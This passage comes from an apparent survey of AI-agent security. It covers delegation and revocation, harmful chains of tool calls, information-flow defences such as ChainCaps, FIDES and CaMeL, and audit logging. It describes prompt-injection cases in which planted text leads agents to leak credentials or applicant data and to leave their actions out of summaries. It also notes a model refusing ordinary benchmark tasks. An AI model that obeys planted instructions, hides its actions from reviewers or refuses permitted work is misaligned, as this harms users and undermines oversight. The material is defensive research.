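DelegateGuard's prototype has no expiry dates, so a grant lasts until someone revokes it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes the resulting problem in coding agents. An agent may need a second file for one step of a task, but a fixed list of permissions leaves that file open for the rest of the run. The paper's program, PORTICO, opens the file for that step and closes it afterwards, so an attacker who plants text later in the task would have less authority to misuse.

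Revocation can also come too late. An agent may read an approval, prepare its action and carry it out after the approval has stopped applying. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in how three agent products handled approvals. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in the other five, it remained in force after the facts behind it had changed.

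Santos-Grueiro also tested five models on tasks in which their authority changed partway through. When they weren't notified of the change, all five usually finished the task with unauthorized effects, even when they could have looked up the current state. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the sink check authority in the same step as it carries out the action. If a monitor checks any earlier, someone can withdraw permission after the check without stopping the action.

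An orchestrator may show signs of being hijacked while its sub-agents still hold valid, narrow grants. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) argues that a system needs a rule for whether a suspected compromise higher in the chain should restrict the agents below before anyone formally revokes their credentials. Suspending them immediately is safer, but a false alarm about one orchestrator could then halt every agent under it.

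### What existing frameworks provide

Developers usually build multi-agent systems with toolkits, and the popular ones leave these protections out. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) sets out eight requirements that a system should meet even if an attacker fully controls the model. The toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them by default. The July 2026 version of MCP's authorization rules did somewhat better.

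| Requirement | MCP |
|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a person at every handover | Partly |
| Each handover can only narrow authority | No |
| A stolen credential doesn't work for anyone else | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly or no |
| Revocation promptly reaches every point that checks permissions | Partly or no |
| A tamper-evident record links each privileged action to a chain of grants | Partly or no |
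| Software outside the model decides what to allow | Partly |

"Partly or no" marks three places where the paper's tables disagree. MCP's lack of attenuation is a less serious failing than it looks, because the standard mainly covers connections to tool servers, not handovers between agents.

The evidence is strongest for LangGraph, where the researchers ran the scenario with a scripted agent. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code, and for MCP they read the specification. None of the toolkits is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own controls. But by default, a sub-agent gets the same broad credential as its parent, and Yao and colleagues found that such toolkits don't prompt the user either.

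Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated a company with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent with its parent's credential could carry out all of them, but only 1.5 on average when a program narrowed authority at each handover. The paper acknowledges that the size of this gap depends on the size of the simulated company. The more useful finding is that, with narrowing, the possible damage depends on the subtask and does not grow with the company. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

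Adding the missing layer appears feasible. Tran-Truong and colleagues connected DelegateGuard to LangGraph and ran it with four models. The agents completed every ordinary task, and data leaked only through the public review comment. A company using DelegateGuard would also have to block its agents from opening their own network connections, because DelegateGuard can block only the requests sent through it.

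Authority is harder to limit when it passes to another company's agent. A2A, a protocol agents use to find and call one another, gives each agent a signed card with its claimed identity. But Wei and Xiong note that the card doesn't limit the authority another agent passes to it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that controls move out of a company's reach as its agents start dealing with other organizations' agents. A company could use DelegateGuard to restrict what its orchestrator sends to a supplier's agent, but if the user then cancelled the task, the supplier's sub-agents would stop only if the supplier's software honoured the revocation.

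## Why permitted tool calls combine into harm

Most of the checks described so far evaluate one tool call at a time. In Ana's case, each call passed, but together the calls gave her contract to a stranger. Stricter checks of the same kind would not have prevented this.

### What a check without memory cannot forbid

Suppose a check looks only at the current call, including its inputs, and keeps no record of earlier calls. Write *C*(*x*) for its answer to call *x*. The agent can make call *a* and then call *b* whenever

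*C*(*a*) = allow and *C*(*b*) = allow

because the answer to *b* is the same whether or not *a* came first. A check that permits each call must therefore permit one after the other. Let *a* be "read the salary file" and *b* be "send this paragraph to an outside address". A company that sometimes needs its agent to do each of these things cannot use such a check to forbid *a* followed by *b*. The check can't treat the two orders differently either, although sending the paragraph before reading the salaries leaks nothing.

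The check could scan the paragraph and block the call if it contains salaries. This works for text with a recognizable form, such as the access keys that GitHub's scanner catches. But a sentence about what engineers earn could come from the confidential file or from a newspaper, and the call would be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, the check needs a record of what the agent did earlier or where the sentence came from.

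In a similar example from *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026), network access is appropriate for a weather query but unsafe once the agent has read sensitive local data. The system judged all 20 of the paper's test scenarios correctly, but did substantially worse without its rules about combinations and about whether tools behaved as declared.

Checking tools in pairs can miss a conflict among three. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes three tools that may each run in only two zones of a company's network: the first in A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. Any two of the tools have a zone in common, but no zone allows all three.

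Their system merges the rules of all the tools before the agent starts work. This is safe but restrictive. With 16 sample policies, its default mode refused 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode, which lets tools without clearance handle sensitive data inside the organization, refused 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These are shares of possible combinations, not of actual tasks, but an agent that can rarely use three tools together would struggle with ordinary office work. Most designs therefore apply restrictions during the task, based on which data the agent reads.

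Surapani and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether any two permitted tools, used together, would disclose more than a task requires, and whether anything limits their combined use. They think most deployments can't yet give a satisfactory answer.

### How common harmful combinations are

In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) searched 20 popular open-source agent applications for harmful combinations of tool calls. Their program found 199 tools that can do something dangerous, such as running a command, and worked backwards to other tools whose output could reach them. In one chain, an agent searches the web for a software patch, downloads it, saves it as a file and runs it. The program wrote requests that made the agent follow each chain, then added harmful input to see whether it took effect.

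It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. A malicious user could trigger 225, while the other 140 started from outside content such as a web page. The number of separate flaws is probably smaller, because the 365 chains end in at most 199 dangerous tools, so some chains must share a tool.

Wu and colleagues also worked hard to steer the agents. In a sample of 200 chains, agents followed the intended chain only 27% of the time before the program refined its requests. The count therefore shows how many harmful chains are possible, not how often they occur. It covers five technical kinds of attack, including running commands and altering database queries, so it would not include an agent that emailed a confidential file.

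*STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) tested whether models notice when a user leads them into harm through a series of innocent-looking requests. In one case, the user asks the agent to compress an important patent application, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to free up space by deleting all compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

Across 483 cases and eight models, none newer than the GPT-4.1 generation, the attacker reached the goal 91.2% of the time within three attempts at the final step. The rate was 35.5% in a smaller test on real MCP servers, where the attacker could see the tools but not the data behind them.

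The attacker here is the user, so these rates don't measure how often planted text would work. The researchers also made up the earlier part of each conversation rather than having the model take part. On a subset of 390 cases, the full method, which splits up the task, succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single direct request still succeeded 72.8% of the time.

As a defence, the researchers told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms of each action in light of the whole conversation. The attack success rate on the first attempt fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third attempt it had risen to 86.7%. Even a model with the full history can't be relied on to judge it, which is a reason to have software outside the model do so.

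### ChainCaps and budgets that only shrink

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) calls the underlying problem permission laundering. Restricted data reaches a forbidden destination through a series of calls that are each permitted. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for an executive summary. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the result to a distribution list. The email discloses confidential salaries even though nobody attacked the agent.

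ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that handles every call between the agent and its tool servers. It gives each piece of data, or value, a budget, the set of sinks the value may still reach. Each sink combines an operation with a scope, such as writing files in a particular folder. Permission for a broad scope includes the narrower ones inside it. An administrator chooses the initial budget, Init(*o*), for data from each source *o*.

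The transfer rule covers what happens when a tool *t* turns the values *x*₁ to *xₖ* into a new value *y*:

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*xₖ*)

*B* is a value's budget, and ∩ denotes the items that all the sets share. Pass(*t*) is the widest budget the tool's output may have.

The sink rule applies before a call that has an effect, such as sending a message. The proxy works out the permission the call requires, Req(*t*, *a*), from the tool *t* and its inputs *a*. It also collects the set *D*(*a*) of values that contributed to those inputs. The call goes ahead only if

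Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ *B*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*(*a*)

where ∈ means "is in".

Take a summary that combines salaries with public news, and leave out the scopes for simplicity:

- *B*(salaries) = {show to user}
- *B*(news) = {show to user, send to web}
- Pass(summarize) = {show to user, send to web}

The transfer rule gives

*B*(summary) = {show to user, send to web} ∩ {show to user} ∩ {show to user, send to web} = {show to user}

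The user can read the summary. If the agent tries to post it to a web address, the proxy blocks the call because it requires "send to web", which is not in the summary's budget. Translating or reformatting the summary with another tool first makes no difference, because an intersection with {show to user} cannot contain any other permission.

Jiang and colleagues prove this in general as the non-amplification theorem. If ChainCaps allows a call without a special exception, and *O*(*a*) is the set of all the original sources behind the call's inputs, then

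Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ Init(*o*) for every *o* in *O*(*a*)

The proof follows the data from its source. A new value starts with the budget Init(*o*). Every later step intersects budgets, which can remove permissions but not add them, so a value's budget is always a subset of each of its sources' initial budgets. If that budget contains the permission the sink rule requires, every source had that permission from the start.

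Ana's contract could have a budget that lets the assistant show the contract to her and email it to her lawyer. The assistant could then do the legitimate task but not the theft, whichever text it obeyed. Someone would have to add the lawyer to the budget in advance or approve an exception, which ChainCaps grants as a signed, single-use token for a specific request. The theorem also offers no protection when a permitted sink is public, as with the code review comment in Tran-Truong and colleagues' Proposition 1.

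### How well ChainCaps worked

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 82 tasks, of which 56 contained an attack and 26 were ordinary work. Each model attempted every task three times with ChainCaps and three times without it.

| Model | Attack success rate without ChainCaps | Attack success rate with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
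| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, the models completed all the ordinary tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this kind of failure, so the rates without ChainCaps don't estimate how often it happens in real use. To test attacks they hadn't devised themselves, they adapted 46 from other benchmarks and replayed recordings of them through the proxy, which blocked every one.

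These results depend on good manifests, which describe what a tool reads, what effects it can have and how far its output may travel. With manifests written by experts, ChainCaps blocked every attack in a separate test and let the agent finish all its ordinary tasks. With manifests written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive ones, it blocked 27.3%, and the agent completed half of its ordinary tasks. The percentages fit 10 and 3 attacks out of 11, so the test may have been small, but the drop is large enough to matter. The operator of a malicious server could also write an overly permissive manifest on purpose, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ChainCaps does not protect against this.

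A second problem is that the proxy, like a host, can't tell which text in the context led to a call, so ChainCaps keeps one budget for the whole context. Once the agent has read the salaries, it can't post even the public news. On difficult but harmless tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked the agent 45% of the time. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a less sweeping method. It keeps fingerprints of the text an agent has read and looks for copied fragments in the agent's outgoing calls. In one attack it targets, a maintenance guide tells the agent to copy a "deployment check" value, which is actually the server's secret credential, from a local file into a public internet record. Matching copied text doesn't interfere with unrelated work in principle, but it can miss passages the agent has rewritten. AGATE also blocked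 at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, because legitimate work involves copying too.

ChainCaps also can't control effects that its proxy can't observe. Once an agent runs a script, the proxy can no longer track the data, as happened with the host in LayerX's calendar attack. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used scripts or shell commands this way, or relied on planted instructions.

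### FIDES and sensitivity labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels data instead of listing its permitted sinks. Information-flow control software tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. Like the labels for GitHub's server, a FIDES label records whether the data is trusted, but it also lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result.

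Suppose the salaries are trusted data that only the HR department may read, and the news is untrusted data that anyone may read. The summary is then untrusted, and only HR may read it. FIDES can enforce two rules on such labels:

- the agent may take a consequential action only if trusted text led to it
- the agent may send data only to people who may read it

The rule about readers keeps the summary away from outsiders, but the rule about trust also stops a simple agent from emailing it to HR as the user asked, because the agent's whole context becomes untrusted once it has read the news.

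FIDES avoids this by hiding the news from the main model, which chooses the actions. It stores the text in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the contents and writes the summary into another variable. The main model can then send that variable to HR without reading the news. If the main model needs to know something about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, the second model can be limited to answering yes or no. A planted instruction can still make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't pass the instruction on to the main model.

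Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent and never against FIDES with its rules switched on. But FIDES completed only 50% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent, averaged over the benchmark's four settings. The paper's headline result is that FIDES did 8 percentage points better than a simple agent, but that agent was under similar rules and completed only 42%.

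With o1, which reasons better, the lead over the simple agent grew to 16 points. Both models are old, and a newer one would probably handle the variables better. Some of the failures were by design, though, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is meant to prevent.

Jiang and colleagues argue that ChainCaps is better suited to chains of tools than a system of labels. With *m* kinds of sink, a system that gives each value a single label needs up to 2*ᵐ* labels to cover every combination, or 1,024 for ten sinks, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries. ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of recorded attacks against GPT-5.1, compared with 16.1% for a version of FIDES that Jiang and colleagues built using simple sensitivity labels. The real FIDES can label data with a set of readers and intersects those sets just as ChainCaps intersects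 budgets, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the real FIDES would perform.

In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, Ntousakis (2026) analyzed Invariant Labs' GitHub attack using a single label for the whole session. Once the agent has read a public issue, his gateway blocks it from opening a private repository, even when the user needs private code to fix a public bug. Ntousakis worked through only this case and did not benchmark the gateway.

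None of these systems fully controls what an outsider can learn from an agent's choices. If an agent writes to one supplier when a salary is above a limit and to another when it is below, the choice of supplier reveals something about the salary even if the message doesn't mention it. FIDES doesn't block such leaks, because blocking them all would rule out most useful work. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that, for a certain rule that compares two runs of an agent, a monitor that sees only one run either raises false alarms or catches no violations. Determining whether a choice depended on a secret also means comparing two runs, the actual one and one in which the secret is different.

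### CaMeL and a plan fixed in advance

CaMeL, another 2025 design, has the agent decide what to do before it reads anything a stranger could have written. Like FIDES, it builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to separate a model that can act from a model that reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls.
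2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a second model without tools does the reading.
3. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can apply rules about data before each call.

If the user asks to see a summary of the salaries and the news, the program contains no step for sending anything. An instruction planted in the news can distort the summary, but it can't add a step. It can also influence which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows, for example when the user has asked for an email only if the news is bad.

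A fixed plan does not prevent permission laundering when the user asks for the harmful step. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the user wanted the summary emailed to a distribution list, so the program would include sending the email, and only a rule about data could keep the salaries out of the message. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such rules, so their results measure the effect of the plan alone.

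The researchers found that the plan's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, where every agent used CaMeL, a user asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The orchestrator's planning model never saw the instruction, but the orchestrator copied the summary containing it into a request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent kept to its own plan. The researchers call this failure boundary laundering.

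The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter keeps any data that came from a tool out of the instruction, so the receiving agent's planning model never reads that data.

They tested this in October on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacked tasks per model. The attack success rate, averaged over five models, was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The table shows four of the five models.

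| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | Attack success rate with multi-CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and its task figures leave those 52 out.

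The older models lost most of their usefulness, largely because a CaMeL agent follows a program written in advance. If a file is missing, an ordinary agent can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. Better models anticipate more when they write the program, but the improvement isn't steady. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only 8 percentage points with multi-CaMeL and Fable 5 lost about 20.

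No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark adding CaMeL only reduced the number of tasks the model completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is safe, because an adaptive attacker might still succeed.

### The same summary under each design

The table shows the three designs applied to an agent that summarizes salaries and public news. The CaMeL column assumes there are no rules about data, as in the October tests.

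| Situation | ChainCaps | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks to see the summary | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Text planted in the news asks the agent to send the summary outside | Refused | Refused | Not in the plan, so the agent never tries |
| The user asks the agent to send the summary outside | Refused without an exception | Refused | Sent |
| The user asks the agent to post only the news, after it has read the salaries | Refused | Allowed if the salaries stayed in a variable | Allowed |

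ChainCaps is the easiest of the three to add because it works with existing agents and servers, but it has the drawback shown in the last row. FIDES and CaMeL change how the agent works, which lets them keep the salaries and the news apart but also makes their agents finish fewer tasks. ChainCaps and FIDES are more useful to a company that worries mainly about confidential data going to the wrong place. CaMeL's fixed plan is more useful against harm that involves no secret, such as the software release that a planted instruction started in Rosales's attack on Azure DevOps.

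All three would struggle to protect the patent application that the STAC user tricked an agent into deleting. No confidential data was sent anywhere, every instruction came from the user, and deleting compressed files is normally harmless. To refuse the last request, a check would need a record that the original was gone. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps this kind of record between calls, for example by counting each attempt against a quota, and its core has computer-checked proofs. But it enforces only the rules in its policy, so someone would have had to anticipate the request and write a rule against deleting a last copy.

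## What audit records show after the fact

The defences described so far try to stop a harmful call before it runs. When one gets through, someone has to work out what happened from the records. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a financial company that had plenty of records but couldn't do this.

### A case number on every tool call

The company used agents to check the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product in the United States. An orchestrator directed sub-agents that verified documents, fetched data from credit bureaus and looked up which company policies applied. The orchestrator then recommended accepting or rejecting the applicant, or referring the case to a person. About four in five cases finished the same day, compared with the two to three days typically taken by the older mix of manual work and fixed rules.

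US law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. An auditor therefore starts with one applicant's case and works back to the documents and policies behind the decision. Guda and colleagues report that the company's tool-call logs were good enough for debugging, but the entries lacked the case number that would have linked them to an applicant's case.

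The company fixed this by requiring a case number in every tool call and logging it with every response. Internal auditors could then use one case number to retrieve the full chain of calls, in either direction. Searching also took less work, because the work depends on the number of events in one case rather than the size of the whole log.

This required developers to change every existing tool to accept the number and pass it on, then test and validate each tool again. Guda and colleagues call this a substantial change but don't quantify it. They advise companies to settle such requirements before building any tools. The company's audit files are confidential, so outsiders can't check how well the repair worked.

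### Three calls and two logs

Suppose both of Ana's tool servers had kept logs on the morning the stranger's email arrived.

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02:10 | Mail server | Ana's account read 14 new messages |
| 9:02:18 | File server | Ana's account read the newest contract |
| 9:02:31 | Mail server | Ana's account sent a message to an outside address |

The mail server's log proves that the stranger's email was among the 14 messages and that a message later went out with a valid credential. If the server keeps copies of sent mail, its copy of that message proves that the contract was in it. The file server's log proves that a program running under Ana's account opened the file.

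Ana's name appears in both logs, and the times suggest that the events are connected, but the logs don't prove it. Ana might have opened the contract herself to check a date while her assistant answered an unrelated email. Even the copy of the sent message doesn't show whether Ana or the assistant wrote it.

Only the host can connect the three entries. Its record can show that all three calls came from one session, that the session began with Ana's request to deal with routine mail, and that the contract's text was in the context when the model wrote the message.

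No log shows which text made the model act. In this case an investigator could be fairly confident, because the stranger's email asked for the contract and gave the address the contract was sent to. But suppose Ana's business partner had also written that morning, asking her to send the newest contract to the same address. The host's record would look the same whether the model had followed the partner or the stranger. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes the general problem that the same action may continue the user's request or result from outside content.

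Signing the records doesn't solve the problem either. Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature can prove that the key holder authorized a step, but not that a person intended its particular effect.

### Testing which text made the difference

Investigators can run experiments as well as read the log. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes changing one step, running the agent again and checking whether the outcome changes. Ana's host could rerun the morning's session with and without the stranger's email, using a simulated mail tool that sends nothing. If the agent tried to send the contract in most runs with the email and in none without it, the email was almost certainly the cause. This test requires the full saved context, the same version of the model, and several runs of each kind, because the model's actions can vary between runs.

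Other methods score each part of the record by its apparent influence on the action. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) includes a case study of an agent that leaked a user's address data after reading an email. The paper's method picked out the email and then the planted sentence within it. The sentence was a blatant command, so the case doesn't show how the method would handle a well-disguised one.

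Results on larger collections are more modest. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, wrote 1,396 questions about agents' actions, each with one earlier step as the answer. The right step depends on the question. When an agent cancels a flight reservation, for example, its reason may come from an airline policy, while the reservation number comes from the customer's message. On the 1,041 questions held back for the main test, their system found the right step 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general-purpose model they tried. Newer models may do better. Liu and colleagues note that even a correct answer describes the visible record, not the computation inside the model.

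### The agent's own explanation

Investigators could also read the agent's stated reasons. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), Yun, Kim and colleagues studied saved runs of agents doing simulated banking tasks. Before each tool call, the agents had to explain the action and cite the inputs behind it, using labels such as "in-3". In one run, an agent read a bill, sent the payment to the account number printed on it and cited in-3.

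Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna were given the records of 64 actions and asked which earlier record each citation referred to. In 28 cases, answering required a table linking the labels to the records. Without the table, Sonnet still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Sonnet was right in 22, but these were guesses that the evidence didn't support. With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 cases and Luna in 21.

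An ordinary program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes in the 64 cases, with or without the table. A company that wants to use these explanations as evidence should therefore save the table and use a program for exact matching. Even then, a citation proves only what the agent stated. An agent misled by planted text may sincerely cite the bill, or it may give a reason that had no effect on its choice.

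### What a useful record contains

Seven fields would answer most of an investigator's questions about the message that carried Ana's contract.

| Field | What it would contain | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Ana | Whose authority the agent used |
| Agent | Her assistant, its model version and the session | Whether Ana or software made the call |
| Task | Her request to deal with routine mail, with a task number | What she had asked for |
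| Grant | The permission to send mail and whether it was still valid | Whether the rules allowed the call |
| Source of content | The contract for the text, the stranger's email for the address | Where the data had appeared earlier |
| Approval | Who approved the call, when, and exactly what the prompt displayed | What Ana knowingly agreed to |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message | Whether the harm took place |

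The approval field should record more than a yes or no. In the WhatsApp attack, a record of the user's click would have suggested informed consent, even though the stolen chat history was out of view in the approval prompt.

The source field is the hardest to fill in. A host can search for the address and find it in the stranger's email, but a search can't show whether the email influenced a decision. Guda and colleagues propose comparing the recorded reasons for a decision with those that the company's policy should have produced. This would expose planted text that pushed a decision away from the policy, but not planted text whose effect happened to agree with it.

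*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for audit records to cover more, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. When several agents work together, it makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping the records consistent.

### The attribution gap

Audit records often lack the task field, even when the credentials are valid. Surapani and colleagues define the attribution gap as "authenticated calls that cannot be attributed to a human-authorized task". They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate and passes every check. In the Azure DevOps attack, for instance, the calls carried the reviewer's credentials, but nobody had asked for a software release.

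Audit records become harder to connect to the original request as agents pass work to one another. Each agent may log its own part correctly, while a summary passed between them leaves out that request. MCP's access tokens don't solve this, because they don't carry the identity of the person behind the agent from one handover to the next. Recording every grant and revocation of authority would preserve the chain of authority, but an investigator would still have to match it to the task.

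Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They infer that accountability is missing in about three-quarters of deployments. That goes too far, since the remaining 72% could include organizations that can trace actions in most of their environments.

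The gap in audit records is widest between companies. If one company's agent hands a job to another's and the result does damage, each company has only its own log and a reason to interpret it in its own favour. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that a neutral party should be able to verify who asked whom to act, and who approved it, without trusting either company.

### Who keeps the record

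An operating system keeps its audit trail where the programs it monitors can't change it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI lack this separation because they keep their own records in files that their tools can modify. The study tested whether such protections exist, not how often anyone exploits their absence.

The agent itself may be under investigation. The hidden text in the Azure DevOps attack told the agent to leave its actions out of its summary, so the reviewer couldn't rely on the agent's account. If an attacker can influence the agent and the agent controls the log, the reviewer can't rely on the log either. An unreliable log also weakens other defences, such as monitors that check the call history for suspicious sequences.

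Software outside the model can create an independent record by writing each entry as the event happens and storing it where the agent has no permission to change it. In many designs, each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, so the hashes no longer match if someone later changes or removes an entry. These measures protect entries after they are written, but they don't prove that the entries were true or that the software recorded every event. The company running the system could also rewrite the whole store undetected unless an outside party holds a copy of the hashes.

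### Records for long-running agents

Even an independent log of tool calls may not show how a long task went wrong. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) trace an example in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

1. An agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction.
2. The page is so long that the host shortens the context by summarizing it, and the summary drops one of the user's restrictions.
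3. The agent saves part of the page to its long-term memory.
4. In a later session, the agent retrieves that memory and takes a forbidden action.

A tool log for the later session records the action but not the web page or the lost restriction. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) also describes a delay between cause and action, in which the main cause of one disclosure was an instruction stored in the agent's memory.

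Shah and Kathrotia therefore record each time information moves, including when the host summarizes the context, when the agent saves a memory and when one agent passes work to another. Each entry identifies the input and output text, so an investigator can trace the forbidden action back to the web page.

The test used 240 runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. There were six kinds of fault, including a planted instruction, a lost restriction and an approval used twice.

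| Record | Violations caught | False alarms in ordinary runs | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| A common standard for tracing agents | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Every transfer of information | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Leaving out the links between pieces of text reduced the last figure from 98.3% to 48.3%, a larger drop than leaving out any other tested part of the record caused.

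The researchers chose faults that occur at the points their system records, so the table doesn't show how the system would perform on faults nobody had planned for. The 16.7% for tool logs is 20 of 120 faulty runs. Each kind of fault had 20 runs, so the percentage may largely reflect which kinds the researchers included. They also acknowledge that the method still needs testing on live agents in real businesses. Still, the test shows that some failures leave almost no trace in a list of tool calls.

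Basic recording took little time and storage. Most entries took 12 to 22 microseconds, and summaries took about 82. An entry averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the full text behind the entries and the checks that need a language model. An agent that works through screenshots could produce gigabytes.

### Late, private and often unread

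Ana could use an audit record to find out what the stranger has and warn the other party to the contract. A record would also give a rejected credit applicant something to challenge. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act requires systems that assess people's creditworthiness to log events automatically, and the companies using them to keep those logs for at least six months. But a log cannot retrieve Ana's contract, and a company that spends its budget on logging may neglect the narrower token that would have prevented the theft.

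Some records can also prevent harm while the agent is still working. If an agent crashes and restarts, it may make an approved payment twice. A stored count of how often it has used each approval lets software refuse the second payment. *AttriGuard* (2026) examines the cause of a tool call before the call runs. It checks whether the user's task would still justify the action if tool results could supply facts but not instructions.

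Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete log of Ana's morning would contain her emails, her contract and perhaps the model's reasoning about both. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a log is a valuable target. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping hashes in the main record and the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. A hash can confirm that a known document passed through the agent, but an investigator who doesn't know what was taken will need the text. Shah and Kathrotia also want hosts to keep the original text for as long as the agent remembers anything drawn from it, which could conflict with a promise to delete personal data promptly.

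No person will ever read most logs. At the financial company, the compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new policy was still waiting for sign-off, so the agents kept applying the old one. The company's monitoring missed this, but internal auditors found it. The records were useful because it was someone's job to read them, but by then customers had already gone through unnecessary checks.

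Language models can read more records than auditors, but on Liu and colleagues' benchmark even the best system chose the wrong step about a third of the time. Ordinary programs are more dependable for narrow questions, such as whether a payment has an approval. Guda and colleagues propose running such checks before a decision takes effect and sending any case with an incomplete record to a person. Staff would then have fewer records to read, but the checks would miss tool calls that bypass the logging software, since these leave no detectable gap, and wrong decisions whose records are complete.

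For a personal assistant, the user may be the best person to read the audit records. Ana knows she never asked anyone to send the contract, whereas an auditor would have to work that out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. A short list of files opened and messages sent, written by the host rather than the model, could have shown Ana the theft that same morning.
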